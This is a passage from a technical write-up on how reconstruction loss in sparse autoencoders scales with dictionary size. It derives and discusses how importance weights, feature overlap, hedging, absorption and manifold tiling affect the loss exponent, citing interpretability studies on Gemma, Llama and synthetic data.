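The correction is the factor of $\log n$ in the second term. Importance here increases with rank, but more slowly than any power of it, so the exponent still approaches $\alpha$ as $n$ grows, though very slowly. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives a local slope of about $-0.40$ at a thousand quanta and $-0.44$ at a million. For $\alpha = 0.18$, the slopes are $-0.11$ and $-0.13$. A straight line fitted to such a curve would look convincing but underestimate $\alpha$.

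The same appendix includes a variant without the correction. If learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor $C$, the loss falls by $\log C$ for every quantum, common or rare. The result is a pure power law plus a constant. The losses before and after learning still depend on frequency, but only their difference affects the exponent, and that difference is constant.

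### Measured sizes of latents

Nobody can measure $w_i$ for the features themselves, but an SAE's latents are a rough substitute. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. They calculated each latent's mean squared activation over 100,000 new tokens. If the decoder's columns have length 1, this mean is the latent's importance weight, because it includes the tokens where the latent is inactive.

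The mean squared activations, ranked from largest to smallest, fell roughly as a power law in the middle of the range, with slopes between $-1.03$ and $-1.27$. Taken at face value, these slopes imply that $\alpha+\delta$ is between 0.03 and 0.27. The slopes for firing frequency in the same SAEs were nearly the same, from $-1.00$ to $-1.20$. Larger SAEs had somewhat shallower slopes for both quantities. If the same SAE had the steepest slope for both quantities, and another had the shallowest for both, then $\delta$ is only about 0.03 to 0.07.

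This suggests that size varies at most weakly with frequency, but the estimate is imprecise. The fits to mean squared activation had $R^2$ values of 0.74 to 0.86, which is low for a ranked list, since ranking alone guarantees a steady decline. An error of 0.05 in either slope could change the sign of $\delta$. When $\alpha$ is small, a $\delta$ of 0.05 is a substantial part of the exponent. The TopK function also removes weak activations, so the latents look rarer and stronger than the features they represent.

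Among the least important latents, the mean squared activations fell faster than a power law. This part of the curve matters most for predicting the effect of a larger dictionary, since the loss depends on the features still missing. One possible cause is too little training data. Peter and Søgaard used 50 million tokens, or about 760 per latent in the largest SAE, while Koriagin and colleagues' results on another model suggest that about 1,200 are needed.

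In a second experiment, Peter and Søgaard sorted a trained SAE's latents by frequency and, separately, by mean squared activation. Each time, they kept only the first part of the list and reduced the number of active latents in proportion. Sorting by mean squared activation gave a lower reconstruction error at every size they tried. This matches the prediction from the importance weights, but the experiment tested which latents to keep after training, not which features an SAE learns.

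The shortened SAEs performed about as well as SAEs trained at the smaller size from the start. This is expected under the derivation, since the most important latents of a large SAE would be the same ones that a small SAE learns. But the match was imperfect. When both were cut to 16,000 latents, the SAE that started with 32,000 did better than the one that started with 65,000. Peter and Søgaard suspect that latents split more in the larger SAE, dividing a feature's importance among several latents. Splitting would also distort the measured slopes.

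### Importance for the model's output

Importance weights measure how much a feature contributes to the reconstruction error, which counts all directions in the activation space equally. But a small change in one direction may strongly affect the rest of the language model, while a large change in another may have almost no effect.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) approximates the effect of removing a latent with the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation vector. Applying the same approximation to a feature with direction $d_i$ gives an importance weight for the output:

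$$w_i^{\text{out}} \approx p_i\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[f_i^2\,\|J d_i\|^2\right],$$

where the average is over tokens on which the feature is active. The two weights are proportional only if the output is about equally sensitive to every feature.

If this sensitivity varies but has no trend with rank, the output error from missing features falls with the same exponent as the reconstruction error, by the same reasoning as for feature sizes, but if there is a trend, the exponents differ. Both results hold only if the effects of missing features on the output roughly add up, which the small-change approximation doesn't guarantee when many features are missing.

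A feature's importance for reconstruction is related to its importance for the model's output, but the two differ. Peter and Søgaard found a correlation of about 0.8 between an SAE's reconstruction error and how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. These end-to-end SAEs accounted for more of the model's performance than standard ones, with fewer latents in total and fewer active at a time. Some of a standard SAE's latents must therefore represent features that matter for reconstruction but have little effect on the output.

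A large activation can also be a poor sign of importance for the output. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in a small network built for reasoning puzzles, zeroing the most strongly active latents affected the answers no more than zeroing the same number of random latents. However, this network is very different from a language model, and the SAE's reconstruction error, present in both conditions, may have hidden some of the difference.

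Taking the output into account also changes how often latents are active, but not in a consistent direction. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) introduces an SAE that uses gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity, to help choose the active latents. With 32 latents active per token, its median latent was active on 0.24% of tokens, compared with 0.43% for a TopK SAE and 1.10% for an end-to-end SAE.

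## Independence and orthogonality of features

Importance weights add up to the loss only if missing a feature raises the loss by the same amount whichever other features are missing. Either orthogonality or independence can ensure this. Features are orthogonal if their directions in the activation space are perpendicular, and independent if the presence of one on a token doesn't change the probability that another is present. Features can meet one condition without the other. For example, a network could represent "dog" and "leash" in perpendicular directions although the two often occur together, or represent two unrelated concepts in overlapping directions.

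Michaud and colleagues assume orthogonal subspaces and dedicated latents, so how features co-occur doesn't affect the average loss. For example, an SAE might lack latents for two perpendicular features of size 1, each active on 10% of tokens. The squared error is 2 on 10% of tokens if the features always appear together and 1 on 20% of tokens if they never do, so the average is 0.2 in both cases.

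### Cross terms between missing features

Now let the directions overlap. Suppose an SAE reconstructs some one-dimensional features perfectly and misses all the others, which form a set $M$. The error vector is the sum of $f_i d_i$ over $M$, and its average squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_{i\in M} w_i + \sum_{i\neq j\in M} \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]\,\langle d_i, d_j\rangle.$$

The first sum contains the importance weights. The second contains a cross term for every pair of missing features, equal to the average product of their sizes times the cosine of the angle between their directions.

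Independence alone doesn't make the cross terms vanish, because the average product of two independent positive sizes is the product of their averages, which is above zero. But the decoder also has a constant offset, which can absorb the average of everything the SAE misses. The error is then

$$\sum_{i\in M} \mathrm{Var}(f_i) + \sum_{i\neq j\in M} \mathrm{Cov}(f_i,f_j)\,\langle d_i, d_j\rangle.$$

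Independent features have zero covariance, so the second sum disappears whatever their directions. For a rare feature the variance is nearly $w_i$, and the loss is again the sum over the tail.

Trained SAEs do use the offset in this way. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent, perpendicular features of size 1, active on 25% and 20% of inputs. The latent learned the more common feature, and the offset learned the direction of the less common one, with a length of 0.2, equal to that feature's average. This lowers the error due to the missing feature from 0.2 to $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$.

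So the loss is additive if the features have perpendicular directions or are independent, but not if they are correlated and their directions overlap. The table shows the error from missing two features of size 1, each active on 10% of tokens, after the offset has absorbed their mean.

| How often both are active | Cosine −0.3 | Cosine 0 | Cosine 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.186 | 0.180 | 0.174 |
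| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.138 | 0.180 | 0.222 |

The error is constant down the middle column and along the middle row. In the bottom right corner, a perfect latent for one of the features lowers the error by 0.132, from 0.222 to 0.090, and adding a latent for the other then lowers it by only 0.090. The two features are equally common and equally large, but how much a latent lowers the error here depends on whether the other feature already has one.

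### When cross terms change the exponent

Cross terms change the measured exponent only if the percentage they add to the error varies with dictionary size $N$. If they added 20% at 16,000 latents and 10% at 128,000, the measured exponent would be about 0.04 too high. If the percentage grew with $N$, the exponent would be too low.

Nobody can compute these terms for the missing features of a language model. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measured the equivalent terms between latents inside an SAE's reconstruction. Their SAEs had 16,384 latents, 40 of them active at a time, and reconstructed activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, the usual design, the magnitudes of the positive and negative cross terms added up to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length.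 After cancellation, the net contribution was positive, at 15–25%.

Part of that comes from the average activations, which an offset could absorb, and missing features may not behave like captured ones. But if they are at all similar, the cross terms are too large to ignore. How the cross terms change with width is much less clear. When Costa and Tolooshams widened their SAEs at a fixed number of active latents, each pair fired together less often, but there were more pairs, and the overlap between directions changed less. It is therefore unknown whether the cross terms raise or lower the exponent.

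### Why some overlap is unavoidable

SAE dictionaries usually have many times more latents than the activation space has dimensions $D$, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular, but the minimum overlap is small. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) cites the Welch bound, which implies that the average squared cosine between $N$ directions is at least about $1/D$ when $N$ is much larger than $D$. For a million directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the root-mean-square cosine must be at least 0.02.

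Overlap of this size causes little error in the additive formula if it is unrelated to which features occur together, because the cross terms are then negative as often as positive. With random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the cross terms raise or lower the squared error on a single token by about 3% and largely cancel over many tokens. The formula becomes unreliable only where correlated features also have systematically similar directions.

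The decoder directions of trained SAEs overlap more than they have to. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, adding a penalty on the squared cosines between decoder directions. Overlap fell steadily as they strengthened the penalty. They then fine-tuned the language model around each SAE, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems hardly changed. These results are about the directions of latents, though, and the underlying features could be closer to orthogonal or further from it.

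Overlap also affects the features that the SAE has captured. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* explains that projecting an activation vector onto one feature's direction gives that feature's size plus a contribution from every other active feature, weighted by the overlap. With 50 active features of size 1 in random directions, the variance of this interference is about $50/2304$, or 2% of a feature's squared size. An SAE that estimated sizes by simple projection would have an error of roughly this size however many latents it had. This error adds to the loss floor, so it lowers any exponent fitted without a floor term.

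A trained encoder can do better than simple projection. In Costa and Tolooshams' SAEs, latents that were often active together tended to have decoder directions with positive overlap, but each latent's encoder weights were nearly perpendicular to the other's decoder direction.

### How much other latents can rebuild

Overlap can also help, because an existing latent that points partly along a missing feature can reconstruct part of it. If the cosine between their directions is $c$, the latent can remove a fraction $c^2$ of the squared error due to the missing feature.

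If the directions are random, the cosines are roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$, and the largest of $N$ such values is about $\sqrt{2\ln N/D}$. The best single latent therefore removes about

$$\frac{2\ln N}{D}$$

of the squared error. For $N = 10^6$ and $D = 2304$ this is roughly 1%. *SynthSAEBench* includes an exact calculation for random directions, which gives an average best cosine of about 0.15 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 2% of the squared error. (The approximate formula printed there omits the factor of 2 and would give 0.11.)

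A 1% improvement rarely justifies an extra active latent. Under an L0 penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, activating one to recover 0.01 of a feature of size 1 would raise the loss. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, so they can use any slots that the captured features don't need to approximate missing ones. If an SAE picked 32 latents one at a time, each the best match for the remaining error, it could remove about a third of a missing feature's squared error at $N = 10^6$. This share grows with dictionary size, which would add about $2k/D$ to the exponent, or 0.03 for $k = 32$. That is small compared with a tail exponent of 0.5, but not with one of 0.18. The estimate is also on the high side, since captured features normally take up most of the slots.

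A matching pursuit SAE chooses its latents in sequence, as in the calculation. When *SynthSAEBench* put the same features into fewer dimensions, which increases their overlap, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well. The other types of SAE explained less of the variance. So with an ordinary encoder, the harm from interference seems to outweigh the benefit of chance matches.

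Related features can overlap more than random directions do. Bussmann and Leask's "make sure" latent has a cosine of 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, so the neighbour could in principle have reconstructed 12% of the latent's squared norm, ten times the figure for random directions. At a cosine of 0.7, their threshold for a novel latent, the figure would be 49%.

If existing latents reconstruct the same fraction of every missing feature, the loss exponent stays at $\alpha$. But rare features may often be specialised versions of common ones. If so, a larger dictionary contains features more similar to those still missing, so the reconstructed fraction would rise with $N$ and the loss would fall faster than $N^{-\alpha}$. It is unknown how the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest captured feature changes with frequency rank.

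### Correlated features in a narrow dictionary

So far, each latent has stayed dedicated to one feature. Dependence between features also changes which latents an SAE learns, even when the feature directions are orthogonal.

If two perpendicular features are each active on 10% of tokens and together on 8%, and only one latent is available, dedicating it to one feature leaves an error of 0.09 from the other. A latent pointing halfway between the two reconstructs both perfectly on the 8% of tokens where they occur together and recovers half of the squared size on the 4% where only one occurs, which reduces the error to 0.02. Orthogonality makes the loss additive for dedicated latents, but dedicated latents are not the best choice here.

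Chanin and colleagues call this mixing of correlated features feature hedging. In their one-latent SAE, when the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent's cosine similarity with the second was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the first. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent contained a negative component of the second. A strong enough L1 penalty removed the mixing for features that were only loosely correlated, because a mixed latent is active more often. With two latents, the SAE learned correlated features correctly.

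Hedging in language models can be tested by adding latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If the old latents contained pieces of features that the new latents take over, the old directions should shift along the new ones. When 64 latents were added to trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the old directions shifted this way by more than random directions would explain. The shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and decreased with width, but it was still present at 65,536 latents.

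Because hedging helps narrow dictionaries most, it should make the loss curve shallower than $N^{-\alpha}$. If it removed 20% of the remaining error at 16,000 latents and 10% at 128,000, the exponent would be about 0.06 too low. The experiment measured changes in direction rather than in error, so the actual size of the effect is unknown.

### Feature absorption

A wider dictionary reduces hedging but encourages another distortion, called feature absorption. It can occur when one feature, the child, appears only when another, the parent, is present. For example, every word that begins with "short" also begins with "s". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that an SAE with enough latents for both features will often turn off the parent's latent when the child is present and use the child's latent to supply both directions.

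Their proof uses perpendicular features of size 1. Let the child's latent add $d_2 + \delta d_1$ to the reconstruction, where $d_1$ is the parent's direction, and let the parent's latent have activation $1-\delta$ when both features are present. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,d_1 + (d_2 + \delta d_1) = d_1 + d_2,$$

which is perfect for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The sum of the activations is $2-\delta$, so an L1 penalty favours $\delta = 1$, complete absorption.

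The proof does not constrain the lengths of the decoder's columns. If the penalty accounts for length, as it usually does, the penalty on these tokens falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ rather than to 1, so the incentive for absorption is weaker but still present. Under an L0 penalty, complete absorption reduces the penalty from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$.

In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that responded to most words beginning with "s" but not to "short". A latent for "short" fired instead. Its direction overlapped with the first-letter direction about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and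 sparser SAEs.

Absorption can occur without an explicit sparsity penalty, as it did in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 synthetic features. Inputs had about 2.14 active features on average, but the SAE averaged only 2 active latents per input, so dropping the parent's latent freed a slot for another. Peng and colleagues' theorem on hierarchical features covers the case where there are enough slots for every active feature.

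Absorption affects the scaling curve indirectly. In the proof, two latents still cover two features and the reconstruction error is unchanged, so absorption lowers only the penalised loss. With a fixed $k$, the slots freed by absorption can lower the reconstruction error too. Because absorption increases with width, this would make the curve steeper.

But absorption can also add error, because a latent that supplies two directions at once cannot adjust their sizes separately. In a toy example where the parent's size varied, the parent's latent fired weakly at full size to correct the reconstruction. When the parent's size fell to 0.75, the latent stopped firing and the reconstruction contained too much of the parent. It is unknown which effect is larger, and at which widths.

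Absorption also distorts measurements of $\alpha$ from latents. If a parent feature's latent stays off whenever certain child features are present, it fires less often than the parent feature occurs. General features are the common ones, so absorption probably flattens the top of a ranking of latents by firing frequency. This could be one reason such rankings have slopes too shallow for the derivation.

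With a high enough penalty, the parent can replace the children instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family with $k$ active children that share a parent direction and each have a part of their own of size $r$. One latent for the shared direction costs one penalty and leaves an error of $kr^2$, while separate latents for the children cost $k$ penalties. The shared latent is cheaper when

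$$\lambda > \frac{k\,r^2}{k-1}.$$

This formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings. It doesn't contain the family's frequency, so by itself it doesn't change the exponent. But if the children of rarer families differ less from one another, fewer of those children would ever get separate latents, and the loss curve would flatten at large $N$.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, try to reduce absorption by having the SAE explicitly learn pairs of parent and child latents. Its scaling curve could differ from that of a standard SAE even on the same activations.

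### Latents for combinations of features

The same incentive favours latents for combinations of features that are not parent and child, such as "blue square" in the earlier example of coloured shapes. In the extreme case, where two features always occur together, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. This is harmless for the derivation because the pair behaves like a single feature with a larger squared size, and one latent captures it.

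Features that coincide only some of the time are a bigger problem, even when they are independent. Two independent features that are each active on 10% of tokens are both active on 1%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, adding a latent that replaces both on those tokens lowers an L0-penalised loss by $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. Adding a latent for a new feature of size 1 that is active on one token in 900 would lower the loss by the same amount. A large dictionary should already contain every feature at least that common, so using its next latent for the pair would lower the loss more than using it for a new feature.

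Latents that represent combinations of features leave fewer latents for new features, so the reconstruction error is higher at a given width. They probably have only a mild effect on the exponent. If features are independent and follow Zipf's law, the ranked frequencies of pairs fall with the same exponent as those of single features, apart from a logarithmic factor. The share of the dictionary that goes to pairs then grows slowly with $N$, and the reconstruction error falls slightly more slowly than $N^{-\alpha}$.

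This calculation assumes that the encoder can switch off the right latents, which becomes difficult when one feature belongs to several active pairs. It also applies only to penalised SAEs.

### Experiments with known features

With synthetic data, researchers can introduce these complications deliberately and compare the latents with the true features. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), earlier studies with small synthetic datasets generally found that ordinary SAEs recover features in favourable conditions but fail through absorption and splitting when features form a hierarchy.

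The standard dataset of *SynthSAEBench* is larger and combines all of these conditions. Its 16,384 features have nearly random directions in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which each parent has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one child of each parent is active at a time. Weak random correlations also link features regardless of the trees. Firing probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%, and about 34 features are active on each input.

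The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. The best of the five SAE types tested reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means that a latent's activity perfectly indicates its feature. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs did not fully extract it, even though every feature was a single direction.

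In one set of runs, as the random correlations between features became stronger, the explained variance rose for every type of SAE except one whose latents were dying, while the F1 scores fell slightly. Hedging would produce both changes, because mixing correlated features lowers the error and makes the latents less faithful. At this width, dependence makes the loss lower than the additive formula predicts.

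These experiments vary the number of dimensions, the correlations and the hierarchy but not the number of latents, so they don't show how the loss exponent changes. They also don't report recovery by feature frequency. The default Zipf exponent is 0.5, but the derivation predicts a power law only when it is above 1.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) examined how feature recovery varies with frequency, on a smaller scale, in *Position*. They divided 800 features into 10 clusters of 80 and drew each input from a single cluster, with 8 features active, so features in different clusters never occurred together. The clusters' frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. A TopK SAE with 80 latents recovered the features of common clusters better than those of rare ones, and the number of latents matched to a cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4.

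Strict frequency order would have given all 80 latents to the most common cluster, which has 80 features. The fitted rule gives that cluster about 38 latents and the rarest cluster one or two. Some of the spread may come from the matching procedure, which assigns every latent to a feature even when the resemblance is poor. In a similar test with equally common features, latents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.75 with their matched features when there were 80 latents for 800 features, compared with 0.95 when there were 160 latents for 80 features.

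One could test the exponent directly by training SAEs of many widths on data with a Zipf exponent above 1 and adding correlation, hierarchy and overlap one at a time. The *SynthSAEBench* software lets users change all of these settings and can simulate about a million features, though generating 100 million samples at that size takes about four hours on one GPU.

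## Features that can use many latents

In the basic derivation, each feature gets one latent because a second latent on the same feature does not reduce the loss. But some features in language models seem to vary along a curve or a surface, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by giving them more latents. Common features may then take latents that the derivation assigns to rare ones, and the loss may no longer fall as $N^{-\alpha}$.

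### Feature manifolds

A feature manifold is a feature whose values fill a curve or surface in several dimensions instead of lying along one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for these shapes in Llama 3.1 8B by writing sentences that differed only in one concept, such as the day or the temperature, and projecting the activation vectors onto their main directions of variation. The days of the week formed a ring, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape seems to matter to the model's computation.

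The additive loss formula already allows for features that can use many latents. For these features, the loss curve $L_i(n)$ no longer has to reach its minimum at $n = 1$.

### Tiling a circle

The simplest example is a feature whose values lie on a circle of radius 1. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on such points. Four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point. With 8 or 24 latents, the SAEs instead "tiled" the circle, with each latent active only on a short arc, and the total loss was slightly lower than with four.

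A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows where this gain comes from. Suppose $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions. Every point lies between two neighbouring directions, and those two latents can reconstruct it exactly. The sum of their activations, averaged over the circle, is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n} \approx 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}.$$

The mean L1 norm of the activations is 1.273 for 4 latents, 1.055 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. With $\lambda = 0.1$, tiling the circle with more latents therefore lowers the sparsity penalty from 0.127 to 0.105 and then to 0.101, while the reconstruction is perfect throughout. Shrinkage changes these figures only slightly.

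An extra latent on the circle lowers the loss only slightly, but this can still be more than a latent for a rare feature would. If the circle is active on 1% of tokens, a ninth latent on it lowers the average loss by about 0.000012. A latent for a new one-dimensional feature of frequency $p$ lowers it by $0.9p$. The ninth latent on the circle therefore lowers the loss more once every remaining feature is active on fewer than about one token in 74,000. For the 25th latent, the threshold is about one token in two million.

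### Brill's capacity-allocation model

The number of latents a large SAE uses for common manifolds depends on how slowly these gains shrink. Michaud and colleagues analyse this with a model that Brill (2024) originally proposed for neural networks in general, in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*.

Brill wants to explain why task frequencies would follow a power law. He models the possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and connects neighbouring points at random, where a connection means that the same function predicts both. Percolation theory, which studies the clusters that such random connections form, implies that cluster sizes follow a power law when the connection probability is at a critical value. If the grid has six or more dimensions, the tail exponent is $\alpha = 1$ and each large cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4, meaning that four coordinates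 locate a point within it.

A network then divides its capacity among the clusters. With $n$ units of capacity on a cluster of intrinsic dimension $v$, the loss on that cluster falls as $n^{-c/v}$. The constant $c$ is generally 2 for a model that approximates a function with flat steps and 4 for one that does so with linear pieces, as ReLU networks do.

Brill tested the model with nearest-neighbour regression on simulated clusters, for which $c/v = 0.5$. Among 2,000 randomly chosen ways of dividing 500 units of capacity, the best were close to the predicted division. Loss curves measured on 50 simulated datasets also matched the theory. These tests confirm the mathematics, but they don't show whether natural data satisfy the model's assumptions, because the simulated data were built to do so.

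Michaud and colleagues replace clusters with features, capacity with latents, and $c/v$ with the tiling exponent $\beta$. For simplicity, every feature has the same loss curve:

$$L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}.$$

### The best division of latents

The task is now to minimise $\sum_i p_i\,n_i^{-\beta}$ for a fixed total $\sum_i n_i = N$. One more latent on feature $i$ lowers the loss by about

$$\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}.$$

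At the optimum this marginal gain is equal for all features that have latents. Otherwise, moving a latent from a feature with a smaller gain to one with a larger gain would lower the loss. Setting the gains equal yields

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

Latents are therefore spread more evenly than frequencies. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the feature of rank 10,000 is a million times rarer than the first but gets only a thousand times fewer latents.

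Let $F$ be the number of features found, which is the rank at which the allocation falls to a single latent. Then $n_i = (F/i)^{\gamma}$, and adding up the latents gives

$$N = F^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{F} i^{-\gamma}.$$

Substituting the allocation into the loss gives

$$L \approx p_1 F^{-\alpha}\left(\frac{N}{F} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\right),$$

which matches Brill's result. The term with $N/F$ is the loss that remains on features already found, and the term with $1/\alpha$ is the loss from missing features.

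If $\alpha < \beta$, then $\gamma < 1$ and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ keeps growing, roughly as $F^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. This makes $N$ proportional to $F$:

$$F \approx \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1+\beta}\,N, \qquad L \propto N^{-\alpha}.$$

A wider SAE finds proportionally more features, and the exponent is the same as with one latent per feature.

If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma > 1$ and the sum approaches a constant, $\zeta(\gamma)$. The most common features take a fixed share of the latents however large the SAE becomes:

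$$F \approx \left(\frac{N}{\zeta(\gamma)}\right)^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}, \qquad L \approx p_1\,\zeta(\gamma)^{1+\beta}\,N^{-\beta}.$$

The loss from missing features falls faster than $N^{-\beta}$, so it becomes negligible. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological because the SAE finds fewer features per latent as $N$ grows. At the boundary, where $\alpha = \beta$, the number of features found is about $N/\ln N$ and the loss falls slightly more slowly than $N^{-\alpha}$.

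The table shows how many features an SAE with a million latents finds, calculated from these formulas, and the exponent that the loss approaches at large $N$. The formulas treat $n_i$ as continuous, so the counts are approximate.

| Tiling exponent $\beta$ | Found, $\alpha = 0.18$ | Loss exponent | Found, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Loss exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41,000 | 0.05 | 7,500 | 0.05 |
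| 0.35 | 160,000 | 0.18 | 45,000 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 410,000 | 0.18 | 260,000 | 0.5 |
| One latent is enough | 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the missing features cause only about 1.5% of the remaining loss. The curve then gives almost no information about how frequency falls along the tail, and someone who read $\alpha$ from its slope would get 0.05. In this model the loss exponent is always the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a measured exponent is only a lower bound on $\alpha$.

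### One manifold and 100 million latents

A single manifold feature can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature is a manifold, with $\beta = 0.05$, and every other feature needs only one latent to capture it completely. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found only 3 million features.

This can be checked by hand. Let the manifold have $n$ latents and let $F$ be the rank of the last feature found. The marginal gain on the manifold must equal the gain from one more new feature:

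$$0.05\,n^{-1.05} = F^{-1.5}.$$

Solving for $F$ gives $F = 20^{2/3}\,n^{0.7} \approx 7.37\,n^{0.7}$. Since $n + F$ is 100 million, $n$ is about 97 million and $F$ about 2.9 million, close to the reported figure. The manifold's remaining loss is more than 300 times the loss from all the missing features combined.

By the same equation, the manifold already has half of the latents when the SAE has only about 1,600, and about 89% when the SAE has a million.

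These results depend on a loss curve that never levels off. If the manifold could use at most 10,000 latents, an SAE with 100 million would have nearly all of its latents left for other features. If every feature saturates at the same number of latents, the loss again falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ and only the constant changes. With 12 latents per feature, the loss at a given width would be about 1.6 times as high as with one latent per feature for $\alpha = 0.18$, and 3.5 times as high for $\alpha = 0.5$.

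### Loss curves for single manifolds

To test whether saturation happens, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss fell gradually as latents were added. For the higher-dimensional spheres, it did not level off up to at least 10,000 latents, and for spheres of dimension 6 to 8 the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents was about $-0.05$.

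This slope probably understates the exponent that matters for the allocation, because it describes the full loss, including a sparsity penalty that cannot fall much below $\lambda$. A constant floor doesn't affect marginal gains, so $\beta$ should describe only the part of the loss above it. For the circle, that part falls as $n^{-2}$. On a sphere whose surface has $v$ dimensions, $n$ evenly spread latents are about $n^{-1/v}$ apart, and the excess penalty grows as the square of this gap, so it falls as $n^{-2/v}$. For spheres in 6 to 8 dimensions ($v = 5$ to $7$), this gives a $\beta$ between 0.29 and 0.4 if training finds the best tiling. This would still be below $\alpha = 0.5$, but above $\alpha = 0.18$.

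When Michaud and colleagues also varied the points' distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about twice as many latents as the feature had dimensions. The SAEs had probably learned a set of axes, with two latents per axis because a latent's activation cannot be negative. SAEs with a different gating function, JumpReLU, gave the same result.

The reason may lie in the encoder. On a circle of fixed radius, a negative offset confines a ReLU latent to a short arc. The latent's dot product with the activation vector scales with the radius but the offset does not, so the arc widens as the radius grows, and the latent may not fire at all if the radius shrinks. One set of weights therefore cannot pick out the same arc at every radius. A latent with zero offset covers half the circle at any radius, as the latents do in the solution with two per axis.

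Michaud and colleagues consider variation in size more realistic and say this result is probably the strongest argument against the pathological regime. They mention one exception, in which a manifold might have few intrinsic dimensions but "ripple" through many dimensions of the activation space. Using a set of axes would then take many latents, many of them active at once, so tiling could be worthwhile again.

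### Signs of tiling in trained SAEs

If many latents tile one low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring latents should point in almost the same direction. On a circle with 24 latents, the cosine similarity between neighbours is 0.97. Michaud and colleagues measured each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in several Gemma Scope SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were well above those of random directions, but very few were close to 1.

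Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined one of these SAEs, which had 262,000 latents, and found that each such latent's nearest neighbour was dead, meaning it did not fire once in over 250 million tokens. The live latents often responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold during training before the sparsity penalty deactivated one latent in each pair.

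By contrast, in an SAE with 7,680 latents trained on the image classifier Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had a nearly identical neighbour. This could be tiling, but it could also be duplication, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage because splitting an activation between two identical latents doesn't increase the penalty.

The absence of near-duplicates in Gemma Scope is weak evidence against tiling, because many latents can lie on a high-dimensional manifold and still be far apart. Among 10,000 random directions in 8 dimensions, a typical nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of only about 0.94, and among 1,000 it is about 0.88. Tiling would matter most on high-dimensional manifolds, because they have the smallest $\beta$, but the test is also least sensitive there.

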